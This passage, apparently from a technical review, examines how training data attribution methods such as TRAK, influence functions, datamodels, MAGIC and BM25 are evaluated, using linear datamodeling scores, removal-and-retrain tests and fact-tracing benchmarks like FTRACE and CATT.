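These were large improvements, but 0.271 is still a weak correlation. Its square is about 0.07, so the sums of TRAK's scores accounted for roughly 7% of the variation in how the retrained networks ranked on a typical query. Some of the remaining variation is noise from the random seeds used in training.

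The influence function's score of 0.037 is not a fair measure of the method. Park and colleagues' implementation took gradients from the last layer only, because including more layers made the calculation diverge or run out of memory. The implementation was also so slow that they scored only 50 to 100 test images.

TRAK also had an advantage, because Park and colleagues designed it to do well on the LDS. On CIFAR-10 they chose how many of its scores to set to zero by finding the number that gave the highest LDS on the networks they had already trained to compute the scores. This was legitimate because they did not use the test networks, but TracIn and influence functions were not developed with the LDS in mind. On QNLI they removed a non-linear step before BERT's final layer because it made the outputs saturate and lowered the LDS. This affects every method in the comparison, so the published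 QNLI scores are for a slightly modified model.

Park and colleagues also compared attribution scores directly with datamodel weights on CIFAR-10. For each of 1,000 test images, they computed the Spearman correlation between the nonzero datamodel weights and another method's scores for the same training images. The average correlation was 0.26 for TRAK with 100 networks and 0.19 with 20, compared with 0.03 for influence functions, 0.00 for TracIn and −0.03 for random scores.

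TRAK is clearly the closest of these methods to datamodels. However, a value of 0.26 means the two often disagree about individual photographs, even though both predict the outputs of retrained networks better than the other methods do. Some of the disagreement comes from estimation error in the datamodel weights. The comparison also leaves out every training image with a weight of zero, so it does not test whether TRAK and datamodels agree on which images matter at all.

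### What a high LDS rewards

Two methods can disagree about individual photographs and both score well, because the LDS doesn't measure the effect of removing any one photograph. Each model is trained on a random half of the training set, so its output reflects the combined effect of leaving out thousands of photographs.

Suppose one photograph raises the dog's margin by 0.1, another 5,000 each raise it by 0.002, 5,000 more each lower it by 0.002, and the rest have no effect. Suppose also that the effects add up and there is no seed noise. Across random halves of the training set, each photograph's contribution to the margin's variance is proportional to the square of its effect. The strong photograph's squared effect is 0.1² = 0.01, and the weak ones' squared effects sum to 10,000 × 0.002² = 0.04.

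A method that finds the strong photograph and scores every other photograph zero would have a Pearson correlation of √(0.01/0.05) = 0.45 with the true margins. A method that misses the strong photograph but scores all the weak ones correctly would reach √(0.04/0.05) = 0.89. An engineer who wants to know which photograph was most responsible for the answer would prefer the first method, despite its lower correlation.

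The choice of α also matters, because an example's effect depends on how much other data is present. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) describes this with a curve gᵢ(t), the average change in the output from adding example i to a training set that includes each of the other examples with probability t. The LOO effect is gᵢ(1), the Banzhaf value is gᵢ(½), and the Shapley value is the average of gᵢ(t) over t from 0 to 1. When the random subsets keep a fraction α of a large training set, the best additive score for example i is gᵢ(α), up to a constant shared by all examples.

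In the earlier example of two copies of the helpful dog photograph, adding one copy raises the margin by 0.11 only if the other is absent, so gᵢ(t) = 0.11 × (1 − t). Each copy has a LOO effect of 0, but its best score is 0.055 for random halves and 0.099 for random tenths. A method that reports the exact LOO effect therefore loses points on random halves, even though it correctly predicts the effect of deleting one copy from the full dataset.

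Ilyas and colleagues saw this dependence on real images. For one test photograph, a datamodel fitted on random 10% subsets of the training set found a group of near-duplicates that a datamodel fitted on random halves missed. They explain that an ordinary photograph, such as a plane against a blue sky, has many similar training images. Large subsets always contain enough of them, so the output hardly changes and no single image gets much weight. Small subsets sometimes lack most of the group, which reveals its effect. An unusual photograph that depends on a few training images is easier to analyse with large subsets, because small ones rarely contain those images, so the regression spreads their effect over many others.

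It is less clear how much this matters for TRAK. Park and colleagues computed TRAK scores from networks trained on random halves of CIFAR-2 (the cat and dog images of CIFAR-10) and tested the scores on networks trained on random three-quarters of the same data. The LDS was somewhat lower, but TRAK did well on largely the same queries. They did not test subsets much smaller than half.

The choice of output affects the score too. With one network per subset, the loss and the margin rank the subsets in opposite orders, because the loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)). Averaging several networks per subset can change this. If two networks trained on one subset have margins of 6 and 0, and two trained on another both have margins of 2.5, the first subset has the higher average margin (3 against 2.5) but also the higher average loss (0.35 against 0.08), so it is better by margin and worse by loss.

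Park and colleagues chose the margin because earlier theory and experiments suggested that it is close to a linear function of which examples are in the training set. If an output is far from linear, every additive method will score low on it, however carefully the method estimates each example's effect.

### Effects that do not add up

If we predict outputs by summing a fixed list of scores, we assume that an example has the same effect whatever else is in the training set. Heidari and colleagues prove that this is true whichever method produced the scores. Recomputing the scores for every new training set would avoid the assumption, but the LDS uses a single list for all subsets.

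Even the best additive scores can miss a third of the variance in a model's output. Suppose the output on a question is 1 if the model trained on both of two particular documents and 0 otherwise. In random halves of a large dataset, both documents are present a quarter of the time, so the variance of the output is ¼ × ¾ = 3/16. Adding one document helps only when the other is present, which is half the time, so the best additive score for each is ½. The presence of each document has variance ¼, so each score explains ½² × ¼ = 1/16. Together they explain 2/16, or two thirds of the variance.

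By the same calculation, if the answer requires k documents, the best possible additive scores explain k/(2ᵏ − 1) of the variance, which is 43% for three documents and 27% for four. Redundant documents cause the same problem. When either of two documents is enough, the best possible additive scores again explain two thirds of the variance.

Heidari and colleagues tested this on a task they built to have strong interactions. A small transformer had to start from a number and apply a sequence of additions modulo 31, such as 2 → 6 → 13 → 16. They divided the removable training data into 24 groups. Some groups taught the same addition, so one could replace another, and answering a query required groups that taught different additions. They retrained the transformer from scratch on 1,024 of the nearly 17 million possible combinations of groups and fitted several kinds of datamodel to the results.

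On combinations of groups not used for fitting, the linear datamodel had a normalized squared error of 0.669, where always predicting the average would usually score about 1. The best alternative had an error of 0.071. It represents each group by a small matrix that depends on whether the group is present and multiplies these matrices in a chain, so a group's effect can depend on the others. Doubling the number of retrained models from 512 to 1,024 only reduced the linear datamodel's error from 0.687 to 0.669, which suggests that its main limitation was the assumption that group effects add up, rather than a lack of data.

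The interactions also mattered when Heidari and colleagues removed every group that taught one of the required additions. The linear datamodel predicted the resulting drop with an error of 2.74, compared with 1.40 for the matrix chain. Two datamodels that included interactions among up to three groups did worse than the linear one, with errors of 3.87 and 6.29, so more flexibility alone was not enough.

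The gap was smaller on less artificial tasks. When Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on examples about sport and music, a linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance (R² = 0.579) in results on unseen subsets. Another of their tensor-network datamodels explained 67%, though the results varied by several points between data splits. On a news classification task, the linear datamodel's typical error in estimating Shapley values was 0.356, compared with 0.329 for the best alternative.

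These experiments compare datamodels fitted to groups of training data, so they do not measure how much additivity limits TRAK on the 50,000 individual photographs in CIFAR-10. The pooled 0.98 for targeted removals suggests that linear predictions can work well for photographs, while additive scores are most likely to fail on questions that require combining several facts.

### Removing the randomness from the test

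Ilyas and Engstrom changed what the LDS measures by reusing the original run's initial parameters and data order when retraining. This removes the seed noise that would otherwise limit the correlation, so a perfect score of 1 is possible in principle.

The MAGIC paper removed a different random 1% of CIFAR-10 (500 images) in each run, retrained a ResNet-9, and compared the true loss on each query with the loss that MAGIC predicted. The linear datamodeling score was 0.96, while the best earlier methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, reached about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than random guessing.

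MAGIC is an additive method, so its score of 0.96 means that adding up individual effects is very accurate when only 1% of the data changes. Earlier methods scored low in this setting mostly because of how they estimated the effects, not because they assumed that effects add up. The result does not extend directly to the 2023 protocol, which removes half of CIFAR-10. Removing 50 times as many examples could make MAGIC's linear extrapolation much less accurate.

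The comparison with TRAK and EK-FAC also mixes predicting the average network over all seeds with predicting one particular run. Even a perfect prediction of the average would score below 1 here, because a single run differs from the average. Some of the gap between 0.25 and 0.96 may therefore come from testing the older methods on a single run.

MAGIC also needs smooth training, and many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that no additive method can predict well in such cases, and they slightly modify the training procedures to make the response smoother. A high LDS for MAGIC applies to these modified procedures, and MAGIC may not be as accurate for a model trained with a standard one.

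Quirke and colleagues wrote their own implementation of MAGIC and tested it in 2026 alongside three other methods. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on the Wikipedia text in the WikiText dataset, and used 50 queries and 400 retrained models:

| Method | What it uses | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints from the run | 0.387 |
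| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

TrackStar is the influence-function variant that Chang and colleagues developed for pretraining datasets. The 95% confidence intervals were at most ±0.04, so the choice of models that Quirke and colleagues retrained does not explain the order of the four methods. In this test, methods that used more of the training run scored higher.

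The 2023 and 2026 figures come from different models, datasets and outputs, so comparing TRAK's 0.271 on CIFAR-10 with EK-FAC's 0.257 on GPT-2 doesn't show which method is better. The best score has still risen, from about 0.3 for low-compute methods on CIFAR-10 in 2023 to above 0.95 for a method that can differentiate through the training run. Only people who can repeat the training can get that improvement. Quirke and colleagues note that developers who download only a model's final parameters can apply MAGIC or SOURCE to their own fine-tuning, but not to the earlier pretraining.

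## Removing the top-ranked examples and retraining

Random subsets seldom leave out everything that one answer depends on. If ten training photographs keep the dog classified as a dog, a random half of the training set lacks all ten about once in 1,000 draws. A tester with 100 random subsets will probably never see what happens without them. A removal test instead deletes the photographs that an attribution method ranks highest for the query. The tester:

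1. trains several networks on all 50,000 photographs and checks that they classify the dog correctly;
2. ranks the training photographs by score, with the most helpful first;
3. deletes the top k and trains new networks from scratch on the rest, using several retraining seeds;
4. records how far the average margin has fallen and whether the networks now misclassify the dog on average;
5. repeats steps 3 and 4 for other values of k, and the whole test for other queries.

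Some testers report the fall in the margin, and others report the share of queries that flip to a wrong answer. Flips are easier to interpret, but they depend on how confident the model was initially. A drop in the margin from 0.1 to −0.1 counts as a flip, but a much larger drop from 6 to 0.5 does not.

Either way, the effects are much easier to measure than those of deleting a single example. If the margin has a standard deviation of 0.5 across seeds, the average of 20 networks has a standard error of 0.11. That is small compared with a fall of 2 or 3 in the margin, but more than 100 times the 0.001 effect assumed earlier for an ordinary photograph.

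The choice of k can change which method scores better. In the earlier example, one photograph raises the dog's margin by 0.1 and 5,000 others raise it by 0.002 each. Suppose one method finds only the strong photograph and fills the rest of its list arbitrarily, while another finds only the weak ones. Deleting the top ten lowers the margin by about 0.1 for the first method and 0.02 for the second. Deleting the top 100 lowers it by about 0.1 for the first and 0.2 for the second. The second method has the higher LDS whatever the value of k, so the two tests disagree when k is small.

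The test also needs a control, because deleting any photographs can lower the margin. Deleting random photographs from the whole training set is a weak control when k is small. Ilyas and colleagues deleted between 20 and 2,560 images chosen at random from those with a datamodel weight of zero, and the margins hardly changed. Deleting random photographs of the query's own class is a stricter control. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training photographs of dogs, and removing 1,000 of them makes the network less likely to label any image a dog. A method that ranked all the dogs first, in arbitrary order, would therefore beat the first control without identifying anything specific to this query.

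### How many photographs a prediction depends on

Ilyas and colleagues used removal to estimate data support, the smallest set of training images whose deletion makes networks misclassify a query on average. Finding it exactly would mean retraining without each possible set in turn, and CIFAR-10 has 1.25 billion possible pairs of training images, before counting larger sets. So they searched only the sets that their datamodels ranked highest.

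For each of 300 test images, 30 from each class, they deleted the k training images with the largest datamodel weights, for eight values of k from 10 to 1,280. They trained 20 networks on each reduced dataset, 48,000 in all, and averaged the margins. Then they fitted a curve that could only fall as k grew and read off the k at which the average margin reached zero.

They checked these estimates by deleting the estimated number of images and retraining, and only 67% of the test images flipped. Some shortfall is unsurprising because each estimate is the point where the average margin should be zero, so a little noise can keep an image from flipping. Deleting 20% more images raised the figure to 92%, so they added 20% to every estimate.

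For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 training images chosen with datamodels, or 0.4% of the training set, flipped the prediction. (A later passage in the same paper puts the number at 250 or fewer.) For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 was enough. Ilyas and colleagues ran the same search with rankings from influence functions, TracIn and representation similarity, and with random images of the same class. The best of these needed more than 600 removals to flip a fifth of the predictions. Retraining confirmed only 60% of the estimates from these rankings, compared with over 90% for datamodels.

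Datamodels had the advantage of 300,000 retrained networks, but averaging over many networks does not explain the whole gap, because averaging representation similarity over up to 1,000 networks did not make deleting its top-ranked examples any more effective.

These numbers are upper bounds. If deleting 120 chosen photographs flips the prediction for the dog, its data support is at most 120, because a set of that size is enough. A set of 30 that no method ranked together might also flip it. If deleting the 120 does not flip the prediction, we learn only that this set fails. Testers can therefore compare methods without knowing the true data support, since the method that flips a prediction with fewer deletions gives a tighter bound, but they can't tell how close the best bound is to the true value.

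Here, "misclassified on average" means that the average margin is below zero. Three networks with margins of −4, 1 and 1 have an average margin of −0.67, even though two of them classify the dog correctly.

The datamodel weights can also predict data support with no further training. If the dog's average margin is 2.2 and its largest weights are all 0.1, deleting 23 of the photographs with those weights should bring the margin below zero. These predictions correlated highly with the estimates from retraining.

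Relabeling training images has a stronger effect than deleting them, because a dog photograph labelled "cat" stops supporting the right answer and also trains the network toward the wrong one. Ilyas and colleagues took the images with the largest weights for each query and gave them the wrong label that the networks considered most likely for that query. Relabeling 35 images per query was enough to flip half of the predictions. That number doesn't measure how many images the original prediction needed, so the result belongs in the study of data poisoning.

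Park and colleagues repeated the search with TRAK scores in place of datamodel weights. Removing the images ranked highest by TRAK, using 100 networks, flipped CIFAR-10 predictions about as well as removing those ranked highest by datamodels fitted to 50,000 networks. The two methods often disagree about individual images, so quite different rankings did about equally well. One possible reason is that many different sets of a few hundred images can flip the same prediction when removed.

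### Removing captioned images from CLIP's training data

Park and colleagues also ran a removal test on CLIP, a type of model that learns to embed an image and its caption close together. They trained it on MS COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs. CLIP's output has no correct class, so they measured the cosine similarity between the image and caption embeddings, which can range from −1 to 1. For each of 100 held-out image-caption pairs, they deleted the k training pairs with the highest attribution scores, retrained ten times from scratch, and measured how much the similarity fell.

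Deleting 400 training pairs, less than 0.5% of the dataset, produced these results:

| Method used to choose the 400 pairs | Average fall in similarity |
|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.36 |
| Nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space | 0.11 |
| TracIn | No significant effect |

The TracIn result is also a rough control, since it shows that removing 400 training pairs does not in itself weaken the association between an image and its caption. The gap between TRAK and the nearest neighbours supports the earlier warning about judging attributions by resemblance. In one example from Park and colleagues, the nearest neighbour is a picture of a polar bear with a negative TRAK score, meaning that it made the association harder to learn.

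### Comparing more methods on smaller budgets

Bae and colleagues used removal tests alongside the LDS in the paper that introduced SOURCE. They covered two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and RTE, where a language model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In a fourth task, RotatedMNIST, they trained a network first on digits at four rotation angles and then on digits at a fifth, and examined how the first stage affected its final answers.

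For each task, they chose 100 test examples that five networks trained with different seeds had all classified correctly. For each of six values of k, they deleted the k top-ranked training examples, trained three networks, and counted the test examples whose predictions flipped after at most k deletions.

SOURCE flipped more predictions than representation similarity, TracIn, TRAK, influence functions with EK-FAC and random deletion within the class. Its lead was larger on RotatedMNIST, where TRAK and influence functions cannot separate the two stages of training. The CIFAR-10 result is more surprising because that was the only task where SOURCE did not have the highest LDS, so a method can be better at finding the top few hundred images even if it is worse at ordering the rest.

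Counting a query as flipped if it flips at any deletion size up to k makes every method look somewhat better than it is. For example, if a query has a true average margin of 0.3, its margin varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the deletions have no effect, then the average of three networks falls below zero about 15% of the time. Over six independent attempts, the query has a 62% chance of flipping at least once. The random control's flip rate is inflated in the same way, so the useful figure is how far a method's curve lies above the control's.

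*A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images* (Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, 2023) applies the same test to a ranking based only on image similarity. As Bae and colleagues describe it, the method compares images using an embedding from a separate self-supervised model, which learns from images without labels. Like BM25, this ranking ignores the model under study. If removing its top-ranked images and retraining flips many predictions, other methods' high scores on this test may come largely from finding similar images.

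Singla and colleagues also replaced the fixed values of k with a bisection search, which repeatedly tries a size in the middle of the range and keeps the half that must contain the flipping point. For a range of 1,280, the search finds the exact number of deletions needed after trying about ten or eleven sizes. This works only if the margin falls steadily as k grows, as it did in the individual cases that Ilyas and colleagues plotted.

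Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) ran a more recent version of the test in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*. Their InfoLoss method scores a group of training examples by how much more uncertain the model's output on the query would become without them. Their InfoGain method scores the group by how much uncertainty it would remove if the model trained only on those examples. Both methods replace the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, and choose examples one at a time, taking into account those already chosen.

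On Fashion-MNIST, these methods flipped more predictions than every older method at every removal size. On CIFAR-10 they led slightly, and TRAK's curve mostly overlapped theirs. On RTE, influence functions with EK-FAC tended to lead when few examples were removed.

Tailor and colleagues let each method choose only from training examples of the query's own class, because some methods favour that class anyway, which would give them an advantage. The restriction may help their own methods most. Their scores do not use the labels and have no sign, so for a dog query, a cat photograph that pushes the network away from "dog" could rank as high as a helpful dog photograph. The restriction excludes such cat photographs. Tailor and colleagues acknowledge that it may have amplified their results.

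### When the top k are not the most influential group

Deleting the k highest-scoring examples assumes that they form the most influential group of that size. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, examined this assumption by stating the task as an optimization problem. Let θ̂ be the parameters after training on everything, θ̂₋ₛ the parameters after training without the group S, and φ the quantity of interest, such as the loss on the dog. The task is to find the group of at most k examples that maximizes

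φ(θ̂₋ₛ) − φ(θ̂).

Scoring each example once and taking the top k is a greedy shortcut. Economists have used it to check whether deleting a few observations would overturn a study's conclusion. Hu and colleagues prove that this shortcut can fail even in linear regression, where training has one exact solution and no seed noise.

The first failure is that the influence function itself can rank examples in the wrong order. In linear regression, the true effect of deleting example i is its influence estimate divided by 1 − hᵢᵢ, where hᵢᵢ is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that is high when its inputs are unusual. When we fitted a mean to five numbers, every point had a leverage of 1/5, so the ranking was right. Unequal leverage can change the order. An example with an estimate of 0.5 and a leverage of 0.1 has a true effect of 0.56, but one with an estimate of 0.4 and a leverage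 of 0.5 has a true effect of 0.8.

Correcting for leverage gives exact LOO effects, but the top k can still be the wrong group. If the data contain c identical copies of an example with leverage h, deleting all of them has

c(1 − h)/(1 − ch)

times the effect of deleting one. For two copies with a leverage of 0.4, that is 1.2/0.2 = 6. Suppose deleting either copy changes the prediction by 0.1, and two unrelated examples have effects of 0.2 each that simply add up. The greedy choice for k = 2 is the unrelated pair, with a total effect of 0.4, although deleting both copies would change the prediction by 0.6. Hu and colleagues call this amplification, and say that it should extend to clusters of similar examples.

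The opposite failure is cancellation, where deleting two helpful examples has less effect than deleting one of them. After the first deletion, the fitted line can move past the second example, so that example then pulls the prediction the other way. Deleting it too undoes part of the change.

Hu and colleagues recommend an adaptive version that deletes the top example, recomputes the scores and repeats. This avoids the cancellation error, because the second example's score changes sign once the first is gone. In their experiments, including some with neural networks, the groups it selected were more influential, but the repeated scoring takes more computation. The adaptive version would still choose the unrelated pair in the example with two copies, because neither copy looks important until the other is gone.

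A poor result on a removal test can mean that the scores are wrong, or that they are right but adding them up led to a poor choice of group. Repeating the test with adaptive selection would help distinguish these explanations.

Ignoring interactions also causes problems when a developer trains only on the top-ranked examples. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) used influence functions to select 500 to 5,000 training images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Networks trained on these images had a higher test loss than networks trained on randomly chosen ones, because the selection left out whole classes. This was a test of data selection, so it does not show how the same scores would do in a removal test.

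### Every ranking needs its own retraining

The test's main practical weakness is that networks retrained for one ranking generally can't be reused for another, because each method deletes different examples for each query, whereas the stored outputs behind an LDS can be used to evaluate any new method. The protocol of Bae and colleagues requires up to 100 × 6 × 3 = 1,800 networks for each method on each task, although they trained fewer by not testing larger deletions once a query had flipped. Even a small change to a method, such as a new damping constant, can alter the top k and require another round of retraining.

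The compute needed for retraining keeps the number of queries small. If a method flips 40 of 100 queries, the 95% confidence interval is about ±10 percentage points. At the same flip rate, it is about ±14 points with the 50 queries that Tailor and colleagues used for RTE. Testing every method on the same queries makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but small gaps between two curves are still weak evidence that one method is better.

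## Facts with known sources in language-model training data

A removal test needs new training runs for every ranking. A tester who already knows which documents taught a model something needs only one trained model, and can check any number of rankings against the same list of documents. One way to get such a list is to teach a language model facts that it could not have known:

1. choose facts that a pretrained language model does not know, or invent some;
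2. collect or write documents that state them, and record which document states which fact;
3. train the model further on these documents, usually mixed with others;
4. ask about each fact in different words, and check that the model now answers correctly;
5. rank the training documents for each query with an attribution method, and measure how close to the top the documents stating the fact are.

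The test is sound only if the model did not know the facts before step 3 and then learned them from the documents that state them.

### FTRACE's real and invented facts

FTRACE, the benchmark in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, has one set of real facts and one of invented facts. Akyürek and colleagues built the real set, FTRACE-TREX, from sentences in Wikipedia abstracts that the TREx dataset had already labelled with the facts they state. They hid the subject or the object of each fact, which gave 1,560,453 fill-in-the-blank training examples. The 31,479 queries are template sentences with a blank, and each has on average 83 ground-truth proponents, the training examples that state the same fact.

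The language model was mT5-base, which has 580 million parameters. Its pretraining text included all of Wikipedia, so it had already learned many of the facts. The right answer was among its top three predictions for 24% of the queries before fine-tuning and 47% afterwards. A fact learned in pretraining is useless for the test because its loss and gradients stay near zero throughout fine-tuning, which leaves gradient methods nothing to detect. Akyürek and colleagues call this saturation. To avoid it, they scored only "novel facts", meaning queries whose answer was not among the model's top three predictions before fine-tuning but was its first prediction afterwards.

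Each method ranked only a small candidate set for each query, made up of:

- all its proponents;
- the 100 examples that BM25 ranked highest;
- 100 random examples with the same answer as the query;
- 100 random examples of any kind.

A method's MRR on the candidate set is an upper bound on its MRR over the full training set. BM25's MRR is the same on both, because the candidate set contains BM25's top results. A gradient method that scores below BM25 on the candidate set would therefore also do so on the full training set, but one that scores above BM25 on the candidate set might still score below it on the full set.

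FTRACE-SYNTH has 5,000 made-up entities linked at random by 37 relations. Each entity has four names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and the relations appear in several wordings, so a query shares fewer words with its sources. The model answered none of these queries before fine-tuning and 81% afterwards.

| Method | MRR, real facts | MRR, invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
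| TracIn | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Representation similarity | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| TracIn and representation similarity combined | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Every example with the query's answer, in no order | 0.15 | 0.36 |

On real facts, BM25 beat the other methods, even though Akyürek and colleagues tuned the layers, normalization and checkpoints for those methods but did not tune BM25. The gradient and representation scores may also have partly reflected word overlap, since both methods worked best using only the model's word-embedding layer. TracIn did better with checkpoints from pretraining (0.62) than from fine-tuning (0.49), which is odd if it was detecting how fine-tuning taught the model these facts.

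BM25 did better than TracIn on real facts, but TracIn did better on invented ones, where real proponents made up 99.5% of its top ten and only 52% of BM25's. This shows that word matching suffers when sources and queries use different words. It is weaker evidence that TracIn could find the sources in the full set of 3.19 million examples, because TracIn's score is only an upper bound. BM25 has kept its lead on real facts in later work, including *DATE-LM*'s 285-fact test, which is adapted from FTRACE.

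### Deleting the labelled sources

Park and colleagues ran TRAK on FTRACE-TREX with mT5-small, which has 300 million parameters. TRAK had an MRR of 0.42, against 0.09 for TracIn and 0.77 for BM25. They caution that their numbers are not comparable with the original FTRACE-TREX results because the models differ. They then used retraining to check whether BM25 had found the examples that taught the model these facts.

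They took 50 novel facts and made three reduced training sets by removing TRAK's 500 highest-ranked examples for each fact, BM25's top 500 for each fact, or all the labelled proponents. They fine-tuned the pretrained model again on each reduced set and averaged the results of eight models.

| Removed examples | Number removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK's top 500 for each fact | 17,914 | 34% |
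| BM25's top 500 for each fact | 18,146 | 10% |
| All labelled proponents | 10,780 | 12% |

The pretrained model answered none of the 50 queries correctly, and the model fine-tuned on the full training set answered all of them. Removing the labelled proponents lowered accuracy by only 12%, though it should have brought accuracy close to zero if they had been the only source of these facts. Differences in set size do not explain TRAK's larger effect, since BM25's set was slightly bigger than TRAK's and removing it lowered accuracy less than a third as much.

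The starting figure of 100% is too high, though. Park and colleagues chose the 50 facts because one particular model had answered them correctly, and a model fine-tuned with another seed would miss some of them even with all the data. When Yu, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment for *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, their models answered 86% of such facts on average with nothing removed. That 14-point shortfall would account for the whole effect of removing BM25's examples or the labelled proponents. TRAK's 34% would also be an overestimate, but its lead over the other two sets would remain.

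Yu and colleagues compared each reduced set with models fine-tuned on the full data using the same seeds. They also removed the same number of examples for every method. Their largest removal was 11,522 examples, the number of labelled proponents for their 50 facts, and it had these effects:

| How they chose the examples | Share of the labelled proponents removed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
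|---|---|---|
| Labels | 100% | 9 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| EK-FAC | 17% | 30 |
| TRAK | 13% | 8 |
| Dot product of final gradients | 8% | 7 |

The standard errors are between 2 and 5 points. TRAK's advantage disappeared in this version, possibly because Yu and colleagues computed its scores from one model, while Park and colleagues averaged over ten. The finding about the labels still held. EK-FAC's selection contained only a sixth of the labelled proponents, and removing that selection did more than three times as much damage as removing all the labelled proponents.

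How can a model learn a fact without the passages that state it? Park and colleagues suggest three explanations:

- Some of the labels may be wrong, since TREx's annotation was partly automatic. They doubt that errors alone could produce such a large gap.
- The model may combine facts. If one passage places the largest pyramid in Giza and another places Giza in Egypt, the model can name the pyramid's country, but neither passage counts as a proponent.
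- The model may learn a pattern. From "a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" it could work out what to call a person from Korea.

The repeated experiment gives some support to the third explanation. Removing EK-FAC's selection also lowered scores by 11 points on other novel facts with the same relations as the 50, but by at most 4 points on facts with other relations. Removing the labelled proponents lowered scores by only 1 point on facts with the same relations. EK-FAC therefore seems to have found examples that teach the model what kind of answer a relation takes, as well as examples specific to one fact.

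Facts that pass the novel-fact filter may still have been partly learned in pretraining. Akyürek and colleagues note that a correct answer may be "close to the surface" in the pretrained model even when it is not the model's first guess. mT5's pretraining data included Wikipedia, so for many of the 50 facts, fine-tuning may only have brought out such an answer. In those cases, no fine-tuning example would be the real source.

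The FTRACE-TREX labels identify passages that state a fact, but removing those passages shows that the model mostly did not depend on them. A method's MRR on this benchmark, whether low or as high as BM25's, is therefore poor evidence of whether it finds influential examples.

Unlike FTRACE, *Under the Influence* checks that the model learned the target facts from known training sentences. It compares a model trained on a full corpus with one trained on the same corpus without the sentences that contain those facts. A query qualifies only if the first model prefers the true statement (Warsaw is the capital of Poland) to every false alternative and the second model does not. The paper also ranks training sentences by how much more they influence the true statement than a false one, which cancels out influence common to both. The sentences ranked highest by influence functions were, on average,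 relevant to the query, but they did not always state the fact. This agrees with the FTRACE experiments.

### CATT: one change to the training data at a time

With invented facts, there is little doubt about what the model knew beforehand. Yu and colleagues used such facts to build the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), which varies one property of the training data at a time to find out what makes attribution fail. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, on two kinds of invented knowledge.

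In the first task, function bindings, the model learns functions that each return one fixed value. For example, f7 might return v7 for every integer. The function names and values are new words added to the model's vocabulary. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the training documents, which are 109 to 170 words long and span seven genres, including tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. The query "The output of f7(67) is" uses a phrase and a range of inputs that never appear in those documents.

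The second task uses routing rules, each of which sends a category of objects to one of two queues according to a single property. Suitcases with a red strap might go to the Birch queue and all other suitcases to Cedar. A training document states the rule and lists eight worked cases. The query describes a valise instead of a suitcase and gives it a combination of properties that the training documents do not contain.

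Each dataset in the main experiments has 50 facts. Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents stating each fact, N, up to 50. For the function task, they also made a version with one distractor for each fact document. A distractor is a single line, such as "The output of g7(67) is v7", that copies the query's wording and ends in the right answer but concerns a different function.

The measure is Recall@N, so a method scores 1 only if the N documents about a fact fill the top N places. A random ranking scores 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors. These are the results for the function task, using each method's standard scores:

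| Method | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 30 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, less compressed gradients | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| BM25, with distractors | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| TRAK, with distractors | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
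| EK-FAC, with distractors | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

TRAK and EK-FAC did worse as the number of documents per fact grew, and distractors made both nearly useless. Without distractors, much of TRAK's sharp drop came from its random projection, which compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers in the standard version. The version that keeps 126,976 numbers still found half of the sources at N = 50. The other gradient methods did badly even with few documents. On the routing rules, no gradient method exceeded 0.32 at any N, while BM25 always scored 1.00.

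BM25 succeeded because the name f7 occurs only in documents about f7 and each routing rule has its own property words, so a search for rare words finds the sources. It took a few seconds on a CPU, while the job that computed EK-FAC and two simpler gradient scores for 5,000 documents took about 39 hours on one A100 GPU.

The fall in recall could come from having more redundant documents, from fewer repetitions of each, or from both. Every model without distractors trained for about 1,000 steps, so it trained on each document 200 times at N = 1 but only four times at N = 50.

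When many documents state the same fact, the right score for each one may be close to zero. From N = 5 on, the models without distractors answered every function query correctly, so deleting one of 50 documents about f7 would probably change almost nothing, as with the two copies of the dog photograph. The label "source" is correct for the 50 documents as a group.

### Why the gradient scores miss the sources

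Yu and colleagues traced the failures to individual tokens, which are words or word fragments. A document's gradient is a sum of contributions from its token positions, so its influence score is also a sum of token scores. The standard loss averages over a document's tokens, which divides the total by the document's length.

In a document about f7, only a few tokens express the fact, mainly those that give the value v7. The rest are ordinary prose and code. Suppose a fact document has 240 tokens, of which ten score 3 and the rest score 0. Its average is 30/240 = 0.125. A distractor with 12 tokens, of which two score 1 and the rest score 0, averages 2/12 = 0.167 and ranks higher. Averaging only each document's ten highest token scores gives 3 for the fact document and 0.2 for the distractor.

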